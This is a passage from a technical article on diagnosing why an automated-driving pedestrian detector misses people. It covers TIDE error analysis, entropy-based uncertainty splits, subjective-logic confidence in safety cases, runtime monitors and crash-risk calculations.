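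The scores may not be fully comparable either. Average precision ranks detections by confidence, but the prompt did not ask the vision-language models for a confidence score. Still, some systems in the study found objects that YOLOv5 missed, so the images held enough information to detect at least some of the missed objects. A team would have to train both kinds of network on the same data before attributing the difference to architecture. Vision-language models are generally too slow for real-time driving, so Zhou and colleagues suggest using them to check other systems.

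### TIDE: correcting one type of error at a time

Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, introduced a simple way to find out which of six error types costs a detector most. The tool corrects all errors of one type in the detector's output and measures how much average precision rises. It then restores the original output and corrects the next type. The table gives the gains for the detector Mask R-CNN on COCO, with two matching rules:

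| Error type | Correction | Gain at IoU 0.5 | Gain at IoU 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | Change the class | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Wrong location | Move the box onto the object | 6.2 | 18.1 |
| Wrong class and location | Delete the box | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Duplicate | Delete the box | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Nothing there | Delete the box | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Missed object | Remove the object from the count | 7.0 | 7.0 |

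The original scores were 61.7 and 49.7. Bolya and colleagues start from the original output each time because correcting some errors changes the gain from correcting others. For the same reason, the six gains at an IoU of 0.5 do not add up to the full improvement. Adding them to 61.7 gives 83.7, but correcting every error would give 100.

An error type describes the output, and the same type can have several causes. Location errors lower the score three times as much under the stricter rule, although the detector is the same in both columns. Bolya and colleagues found that bad annotations caused 30 of the 100 most confident location errors and 50 of the 100 most confident background errors. Duplicates lowered the score of FCOS more than that of any other detector they compared. They attribute this to its suppression limit of 0.6 instead of the usual 0.5.

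Miller and colleagues traced each missed object through the detector's stages to find which stage caused the miss. They checked whether any proposed region covered the object, whether a later stage moved the box away from it, whether the classifier gave it the wrong class or called it background, and whether suppression deleted a correct box. With the standard backbone on COCO, the classifier caused 78% of the misses in Faster R-CNN and 94% in RetinaNet, while the box-positioning stage caused at most 2.5% in either. The classifier's share included most of the misses that TIDE counts as location errors. Often the detector had produced a well-placed box, but the classifier had scored it too low.

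The root cause may lie outside the stage that failed. When a robot viewed objects from odd angles, the classifier mostly confused one class with another. Miller and colleagues infer that such views were too rare in the training images, and they suggest collecting more images. Faulty training labels can also be the cause. *Robust Object Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery with Noisy and Sparse Geo-Annotations* (2022) found that, for aerial images, filling in missing training labels reduced missed objects, and correcting the training boxes reduced location errors.

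### The entropy split

Some methods try to identify the source of uncertainty from a model's outputs alone. Patel and Jung's indicators, for example, use disagreement among four networks. The most common method splits the entropy of an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately for the same task. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) traces the formula to Ash (1965) and describes it as standard for choosing new training data, declining uncertain predictions and detecting unfamiliar inputs.

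Entropy measures how undecided a set of probabilities is:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) × log₂ p(y)

With two possible answers, it runs from 0 bits (certain) to 1 bit (50–50). Suppose M networks look at the same patch of an image, and network m gives answer y the probability p_m(y). The ensemble's prediction is their average, p̄(y). Because p̄ is an average, its entropy can be written as

H(p̄) = −(1/M) Σ_m Σ_y p_m(y) × log₂ p̄(y)

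The next step is to replace log₂ p̄(y) with log₂ p_m(y) − log₂ [p_m(y) / p̄(y)], which has the same value. This gives

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + (1/M) Σ_m Σ_y p_m(y) × log₂ [p_m(y) / p̄(y)]

The first term is the expected entropy, the average uncertainty of the individual networks' predictions. The second measures how far those predictions differ from their average. It equals the mutual information between the answer and the choice of network. If someone picked a network at random and drew an answer from its probabilities, this is how much knowing which network was picked would help to predict the answer. It is never negative and is zero only if all the networks give the same probabilities.

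Two small cases, each with two networks that estimate the probability of a person:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Average | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both undecided | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Confident disagreement | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

In the second row, each network has an entropy of −0.99 × log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 × log₂ 0.01, or about 0.08 bits, which leaves 0.92 bits for mutual information. The average prediction is the same in both rows, so the split shows a difference that the average doesn't.

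Expected entropy is usually interpreted as aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information as epistemic uncertainty. An engineer might then blame the image for the first row and a lack of training data for the second.

That inference is unsafe. Networks that all shrink the image too much will all be uncertain about the same images, which looks like the first row although the cause is in the model layer. Consistently wrong labels are even harder to notice. If every network has learned to treat people under umbrellas as background and gives such a person a probability of 0.02, the total entropy is 0.14 bits and the mutual information is zero, so the miss can't be detected from either number.

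### Can the two parts be separated in practice?

An early comparison, *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022), found that ensembles separated aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty better than the other methods tested.

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, 2024) tested the split on a larger scale, using twelve methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The rank correlation between the two parts was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method, so images that ranked high on one part usually ranked high on the other. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet, but they estimated that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45. Two estimates from separate methods, each suited to one kind of uncertainty, had a correlation of only 0.15. They conclude that the formula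 is at fault and that engineers should choose an estimator for each task.

De Jong and colleagues dispute that conclusion. If hard images are both ambiguous and unfamiliar, accurate estimates of the two uncertainties must rise together, so correlation alone does not show that the split has failed. They propose changing one kind of uncertainty at a time. Adding training data should lower the epistemic estimate and leave the aleatoric one unchanged, while randomly changing labels should raise the aleatoric estimate and leave the epistemic one unchanged.

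In these experiments, the split worked better than its main competitor, especially with ensembles. Mutual information fell as the training set grew and changed little as label noise increased. But expected entropy, which should have stayed constant, usually rose with the size of the training set. For an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, the epistemic estimate also passed both tests, but the aleatoric estimate again changed with the amount of data.

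Pretraining may explain part of the disagreement. Mucsányi and colleagues started from pretrained networks, and de Jong and colleagues found that such networks behave differently from those trained from scratch. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.985 between its epistemic estimate and the true aleatoric uncertainty in a pretrained model, compared with 0.312 in one trained from scratch. The difference matters for road vehicles because detectors commonly start from pretrained backbones.

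Mutual information is supposed to measure the uncertainty that unlimited data would remove, but a model trained on limited data can only estimate this. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) shows that the estimate can be far off, with large errors even in very simple models whose calculations were exact. In the paper's experiments, choosing new training examples by mutual information still worked better than choosing those with the highest total entropy. Bickford Smith and colleagues attribute this to mutual information being better at predicting how much the next example will teach the model than how much uncertainty will remain in the end.

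The kind of data the team adds also matters. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a small example. All the training data comes from the first of two places, where labels are coin flips. At the second place, the label is always the same, but nobody knows whether it is 0 or 1. The mutual information for the second place is one bit, even after a million more samples from the first. A single sample from the second place reduces it to zero. A detector's mutual information at night may therefore stay high however many daytime scenes the team adds.

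Young also argues that disagreement within an ensemble reflects how developers trained it more than real uncertainty. In one setting he analyses, disagreement vanishes while that uncertainty remains. In another, disagreement depends on the scale of the random starting weights. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) agrees that ensembles capture the part of the uncertainty due to randomness in training, but finds that this seems to be the larger part, which would explain why ensembles work well. The two papers study different settings, so both may be right. For diagnosis, either result means that an ensemble nearly repeats the seed test and, like that test, misses causes that all the networks share.

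The main experiments in this dispute concern classification, where the network makes a prediction for every image. A detector may draw no box around a missed pedestrian, so the team would have to take the probabilities from the network's unfiltered output at the place where the person stood. The team then has reason to try more varied data early if mutual information there is high, or to check the image and its resolution if expected entropy is high. It still has to make the change and count how many people the detector then finds.

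## Putting the diagnosis into the safety case

In the worked example, better images and more night scenes together recover 120 of the 160 missed pedestrians. One new architecture hardly helps, and 40 misses have no explanation yet. These results affect different parts of the safety case. The team has to state how confident it is in each result and decide what to do about the remaining misses.

### Which claim each cause changes

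In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd set out an argument whose main claim is that a machine-learned function meets its safety requirements. The claim depends on assumptions about the operating environment and the rest of the vehicle, including the quality of the sensor readings. The argument is that the developers have identified the insufficiencies and their causes, and have reduced them or limited their effects. It has five parts:

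| Part | What the developers claim | Diagnosed causes that change the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | They have defined the inputs, derived complete requirements and identified the model's limitations | No requirement for people hidden between parked cars |
| Data | The datasets suit the task and their labels are accurate | Too few night scenes; wrong labels |
| Design | The model can meet the requirements, other parts of the system limit its remaining errors, and it works as well in the vehicle as in development | A network that shrinks images too much; losses from compression |
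| Evaluation | Tests show that the model meets its requirements | Leakage; too few rain scenes in the test set |
| Operation | Monitoring and updates deal with problems that appear after release | Changes in traffic since the team collected its data |

If poor images caused the failure, an assumption in the safety case is wrong. For example, the case may assume a clean lens when rain regularly covers it with drops. The team can either add a wiper to keep the lens clean, or remove the assumption and show that the detector works well enough with a wet lens.

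One cause can affect several claims. In the worked example, the 20 wrong labels count against the claim about data. They also affect the evaluation, because removing them lowered the measured miss rate from 18.0% to 16.3%. If the same annotators labelled the training set, they may have marked reflections as people there too.

The 40 unexplained misses belong under the specification, because that is where Burton and Herd put the claim that the developers know the model's limitations well enough to keep the whole vehicle safe. This does not always require knowing the cause. If all 40 people were more than 30 metres away, the vehicle's designers can allow for the model missing people at that distance. Allowing for the misses is much harder if they have nothing in common.

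### Confidence in context, evidence and inference

To assess confidence in these claims, Burton and Herd use a method that Richard Hawkins and three colleagues published in 2011. It separates the safety argument from a confidence argument, which explains why anyone should trust the safety argument. The two connect at assurance claim points, where developers have to justify one of three things:

- Context: the assumptions and definitions are valid.
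- Evidence: the results are trustworthy and suitable for the claim.
- Inference: the claim follows from the evidence.

At each point, the developers give reasons to believe the statement, list the remaining doubts and explain why these are not serious.

A safety case might claim that a shortage of night scenes caused many of the misses. The context would be wrong if the team had tested only on lit streets when the operational design domain (ODD) includes unlit roads. The evidence would be weak if it came from a single training run. The inference would be weak if the team had not compared adding night scenes with adding the same number of random images.

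*Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2019) adds four questions about test results. Can the test set reveal the fault? Does it represent the inputs on the road? Does a good result on the chosen measure correlate with meeting the safety requirement? Does the result extend to untested inputs, including those with unknown triggering conditions?

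Burton and colleagues applied the first question to a pedestrian detector that must find partly hidden people. They identified ten feature maps (sets of values inside the network) that responded mainly to the lower body, then masked the lower half of each detected pedestrian in 383 test images. The maps' response rate dropped from 80–85% to 5–25%. They conclude that a test score can hide an undue focus on the lower body. However, a feature that responds to legs should respond less when the legs are hidden. To show that the focus on the lower body causes misses, they would also have to count the masked pedestrians the detector no longer finds.

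### Grading "sensor noise has been ruled out"

Burton and Herd grade the uncertainty in such statements on four levels taken from the economist Sheila Dow. They combine these levels with Bradley and Drechsler's severity scale, which runs from certainty through mild uncertainty (enough information for a precise judgement) and severe uncertainty (enough for only a partial or imprecise judgement) to ignorance.

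In this invented example, the team runs its detector on images from a low-noise camera. The detector finds 9 of the 160 people it had originally missed but misses 5 it had found, a net gain of 4. The team concludes that it has ruled out sensor noise.

| Level | Source of uncertainty | In the example | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Randomness in the world | Noise differs from frame to frame, so people near the detection threshold may be found in one frame and missed in the next | Mild |
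| 2 | Limited confidence in a measured probability | The 95% interval runs from 3 additional misses to 11 recoveries | Mild |
| 3 | Incomplete evidence | The team filmed only on cool nights, and sensor noise rises with temperature | Severe |
| 4 | Limited knowledge of how the system works | The camera may reduce noise by using longer exposures, which blur moving people | Severe |

The numbers cover only the first two levels of uncertainty. A larger sample from cool nights would narrow the interval, but it would not show what happens in summer or separate the effects of noise and blur. The evidence supports the more limited statement that, on cool nights, switching to this low-noise camera recovers at most about 11 of the 160 misses. Burton and Herd assign high confidence to an argument only if the uncertainty in its statements is mild on all four levels.

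### Subjective logic

Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang developed, represents missing evidence as a separate number. An opinion about a statement consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. With r observations for the statement and s against it,

b = r / (r + s + W)

d = s / (r + s + W)

u = W / (r + s + W)

W is usually 2, and a larger W makes uncertainty shrink more slowly as evidence accumulates. To get a single estimate, the method adds part of the uncertainty to the belief: E = b + a × u. The base rate a is the probability someone would assume without any evidence, usually 0.5. For the statement that a detector finds a pedestrian:

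| Found | Missed | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.833 |
| 900 | 100 | 0.898 | 0.100 | 0.002 | 0.899 |

Recall is 90% in the last two rows, but the uncertainty is much lower with 1,000 pedestrians. For simple counts like these, the result is equivalent to an ordinary statistical estimate with a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how probable each possible recall is. Subjective logic has the advantage of rules for combining opinions from different parts of a safety case.

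### The cone detector

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, apply this to a detector of traffic cones, part of a function that recognises motorway construction sites. In tests before operation, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. The total with W is 2,442, so

b = 2,334 / 2,442 = 0.9558

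d = 106 / 2,442 = 0.0434

u = 2 / 2,442 = 0.0008

Herd and colleagues attach this opinion to the claim about the model's performance. The belief of 0.9558 is not the probability that the claim is true, because the formula for belief does not include the recall that the safety case requires. For this same belief, the corresponding Beta distribution gives about a 93% chance that the detector's recall is at least 95%, but less than a 0.1% chance that it is at least 97%.

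The uncertainty of 0.0008 reflects only the number of cones. Herd and colleagues add more to allow for the unknown quality of the dataset, then update the opinion during operation with a safety performance indicator, a term from the standard UL 4600 for a measurement with a threshold that is tied to a claim. Their indicator counts a frame as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. After every ten frames, the update has three steps:

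1. Form an opinion from the frames with and without violations.
2. Combine it with the opinion about the claim, which amounts to adding the counts.
3. Move part of the belief to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief from the ten frames.

In the following example, the claim starts with the equivalent of 22 successes and 1 failure, and the penalty moves a share of the belief equal to the disbelief from the ten frames. With three violations in ten frames, that disbelief is 3/12, so a quarter of the belief moves:

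| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| After ten frames without a violation | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| After ten frames with three violations, before the penalty | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| The same ten frames, after the penalty | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.06 |

Herd and colleagues include the penalty because a violation should prompt quick action, whereas a lack of violations is only weak evidence of safety. In their simulation, belief dropped when the detector missed several cones, then recovered slowly. Other cones probably hid the missed ones. A short night-time scenario left some uncertainty because it provided too little evidence.

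The method has several weaknesses for use on the road. It treats each group of ten frames as independent, so in the example above, eight groups without a violation would bring belief back to its starting level. At ten frames a second, that takes eight seconds, during which the camera may show almost the same scene. Frames without any cones count as successes, so an empty road increases confidence in the detector. The simulator provides the position of every cone, whereas a real vehicle would need another sensor or a later review to determine which cones it missed. The indicator shows that something has gone wrong, but not in which layer.

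### Why a recall of 98% can mislead

Herd and Burton used subjective logic to show how much a single performance figure can leave out. Their network, trained on German traffic signs, recognised 470 of 480 test images of construction signs, a recall of 98%. These counts give a belief of 0.975, a disbelief of 0.021 and an uncertainty of 0.004. They report a 95% confidence interval from 95.6% to 99.1%, but the usual calculation gives about 96.2% to 98.9%. Their figures are closer to a 99% interval.

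They then reduce their trust in this result with a rule called trust discounting. If t is the belief that the evidence is trustworthy,

new b = t × b

new d = t × d

new u = 1 − new b − new d

Discounting for errors in the network's confidence scores lowers the bottom of the recall interval to 94%. A further discount for combinations of conditions missing from the dataset, such as rain at dusk, lowers it to 91% if the dataset covers 99% of the combinations, and to 70% if it covers 90%. Herd and Burton therefore recommend assuming a recall of at most 94%, even before allowing for realistic gaps in coverage.

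The central estimate hardly changes after the first discount, so the calculation shows only that the evidence cannot rule out a true recall of 94%. The first discount is also questionable, because the count of 470 recognised signs is correct even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated. The discount for coverage is easier to justify, since nobody knows how the network performs in untested conditions. Herd and Burton acknowledge that further studies need to check how well their distributions capture the actual statistical uncertainty.

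### Do the numbers just repeat expert judgement?

Burton and Herd object that the confidence values used in all such methods are themselves uncertain and subjective. The cone detector illustrates this, because its counts contribute very little uncertainty and Herd and colleagues chose how much more to add. Trust discounting on the same 2,440 cones gives a belief of 0.908 if one expert puts trust in the test set at 0.95, and 0.765 if another puts it at 0.80.

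One reply is that the team still makes a judgement when it leaves out the number. Citing a recall of 95.66% without qualification treats the test set as perfectly trustworthy, which amounts to setting the trust to 1. If the team writes down 0.80, a reviewer can ask why. The team can also check whether its decision would change anywhere between 0.80 and 0.95. If it would, the team should improve the test set before deciding.

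This reply justifies using the numbers to find weak claims and decide what to test next, but not treating a belief of 0.908 as a measured probability that the vehicle is safe. Burton and Herd conclude that a safety case needs both measurements and qualitative reasoning about the assumptions behind them.

### Choices after the diagnosis

Suppose the team in the worked example has installed the production camera, retrained the network and tested it on new drives in night rain. The detector misses 7% of pedestrians, which is above the 6% limit. It misses 3% of those within 30 metres, who make up 71% of the total, and 17% of those farther away.

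According to Hawkins's summary of ISO/PAS 8800, developers must tell those responsible for the surrounding system if an AI system does not fully meet its safety requirements, or meets them only in part of its input space. They must also document its known insufficiencies and the inputs that these affect. Here, the team should report that, in night rain, the detector meets the limit up to 30 metres but misses 17% of pedestrians beyond that distance.

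It then has four choices, which it can combine:

- Repair the layer at fault. This is the most direct remedy if the team knows the cause. To bring the rate down further, the team would first have to investigate the remaining misses.
- Restrict the ODD. At 45 km/h, a car with a reaction time of half a second and braking of 4 m/s² stops in about 26 metres, within the range where the detector meets the limit. The car must then reliably recognise night rain and slow down.
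- Add a redundant sensor or a monitor. If a radar detects 80% of pedestrians and its misses are independent of the camera's, the two together miss 0.07 × 0.20, or 1.4%. If the radar misses half of the people the camera misses, the combined rate is 3.5%. The team therefore has to test the radar on the people the camera missed.
- Renegotiate the requirement. Burton and Herd accept a weaker requirement for the model if the vehicle compensates with redundant perception or more careful planning. Without such a measure, raising the limit from 6% to 7% makes the detector compliant but nobody safer.

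*Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) describes four designs for a monitor. In its example, a vehicle follows another and estimates the friction under the leader's tyres. If the estimate is too low, the follower underestimates how hard the leader can brake and drives too close. At 72 km/h, the leader's braking distance is about 41 metres with a friction coefficient of 0.5 and about 20 metres with 1.0, so the safe gap is about 20 metres longer at the higher friction.

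An uncertainty supervisor uses the estimate if its uncertainty is below a fixed limit, and otherwise assumes the worst case. A safety margin selector instead uses the uncertainty for every possible value to choose one that is safe enough. If 0.5 has a 20% chance of being too low and 0.7 has a 1% chance, a selector with a 1% limit uses 0.7, and the gap is about 9 metres shorter than in the worst case. The other two designs are adaptive versions of these and allow more uncertainty when a crash would be less severe, such as at very low speed.

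A similar supervisor could slow a car whenever the uncertainty about pedestrians is too high, perhaps using the estimate from an uncertainty wrapper. The designs of Groß and colleagues work whatever the cause of the uncertainty, but the diagnosis still affects the choice of monitor. If the lens is dirty, a second network using the same camera is likely to miss the same people, so a radar would be a better choice.

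Sometimes none of these choices is enough. Burton and Herd think that developers can make a convincing argument if they understand either the environment and task or the system's behaviour well, but not with current methods if all three are highly uncertain. In that case, the developers have to simplify the task or restrict the ODD much further.

### From component errors to crashes

To decide whether a weaker requirement is acceptable, engineers need to know how a missed detection affects the risk of a crash. Salay and colleagues call their template for this part of the argument the Integration Safety Case for Perception. It starts from the vehicle's hazard analysis and pairs each dangerous scenario with the sequences of perception errors that could cause a crash in it. For each pair,

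P(crash) = P(scenario) × P(error sequence | scenario) × P(crash | scenario and error sequence)

The developers add up the results, add an allowance for scenarios the hazard analysis missed, and compare the total with the risk they are allowed.

For the stopped car, a crash requires at least 14 missed frames. Salay and colleagues calculate that this many are missed in at most about 1 in 10,000 approaches. They assume that such an approach occurs at every intersection, that there is an intersection every 500 metres, and that every such error sequence ends in a crash, which gives up to one crash per 5,000 kilometres. This is a cautious upper bound, not a forecast, but it is far too high to support a release.

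Even a small increase in the permitted rate of missed frames can matter. If misses are independent, raising the rate from 6% to 7% makes at least 14 misses in 55 frames nearly six times as likely, increasing the chance from about 1 in 300,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

The cause of the misses can matter more than their rate. Salay and colleagues point out that errors from rain may be independent from frame to frame, while errors from a car's reflective surface persist throughout the approach. At a miss rate of 6.7%, independent errors lead to 14 or more misses in about 1 in 87,000 approaches. If instead 6.7% of cars have a surface that makes the detector miss them in every frame, and it never misses the others, the figure is about 1 in 15. The team therefore needs the diagnosis to choose the right formula for the failure rate, as well as the right repair.

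### What to test again after a repair

Salay and colleagues designed their template so that a new version of the detector does not require a new safety case. The developers recalculate the detector's error rates for each scenario and condition, and the higher-level results follow from the same formulas. The test sets can remain the same, provided that the inputs have not changed. Other tests depend on the repair:

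| Change | What needs testing again |
|---|---|
| Training data, labels or network | Every condition in the ODD, the version on the vehicle's processor, and any monitor tuned to the old detector |
| Camera | All of the above with new recordings, plus alignment with the other sensors |
| Confidence threshold or post-processing | Missed and false detections, and the tracker's response to them |
| ODD | Whether the vehicle recognises the new limits and responds safely, and the overall error rate with the new mix of conditions |
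| Requirement | The measures that compensate for the weaker detector |

An update that improves detection in a rare condition can still increase the overall miss rate if it makes detection slightly worse in a common one. Suppose that 2% of pedestrians appear in night rain and 90% in daylight. Reducing the night-rain miss rate from 16.3% to 7% lowers the overall miss rate by 0.19 percentage points. If the same update raises the daylight miss rate from 2.0% to 2.3%, it adds 0.27 points, for a net increase of about 0.08 points. Whether that is acceptable depends on how dangerous each kind of miss is.

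### Field evidence that reopens the argument

Burton and Herd describe safety assurance as a cycle that continues after release. The developers must revisit the safety argument if they discover a previously unknown triggering condition, if observations contradict an assumption, or if the system or its environment changes. They may have to restrict the vehicle's use or withdraw it until they have a new argument. Good results in the field can justify fewer restrictions, but only after the developers repeat the assessment.

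The team can also use a diagnosis to make predictions and check them in the field. If the repaired detector misses 7% of pedestrians in night rain during testing, the team should expect about 70 misses among 1,000 such pedestrians on the road, with a standard deviation of about 8 if the misses are independent. If the team finds 95 misses, the repair is less effective than the test suggested, or road conditions differ from those in the test drives. Even if the total is near 70, the team should check who was missed. If nearly all of them are wearing dark raincoats, the team has found a condition that it should have reported separately.

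The team should decide before release which results will trigger an investigation. Herd and colleagues suggest acting on a drop in confidence only if it lasts for a minimum time or number of observations, so that the system does not keep switching back and forth. Waiting is reasonable before retraining or collecting data, but a collision or near miss should trigger an investigation immediately.

### A checklist for reviewers

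A reviewer who has to judge a claimed root cause can ask:

1. Does the claim name something in the task, sensors, data or model that the team can change, or only a condition such as rain?
2. How many misses disappeared when the team changed only that thing, and how wide is the uncertainty interval?
3. Could the tests have detected each cause that the team ruled out, including causes that mask each other?
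4. How many misses remain unexplained, and do they have anything in common?
5. Which figures come from counts and which from judgement, and would a different judgement change the decision?
6. Did the team test the repaired version on the vehicle's own hardware, with new drives and in conditions where the old version worked well?
7. Does the safety case say where the component still fails its requirement, and who has to compensate for that?
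8. What field evidence would show that the diagnosis was wrong, and who is responsible for looking for it?

If the team has never changed the suspected cause and measured the effect, it cannot answer the second question. The safety case should then describe the cause as suspected, and the vehicle should keep any restrictions that protect people if the suspicion is wrong.
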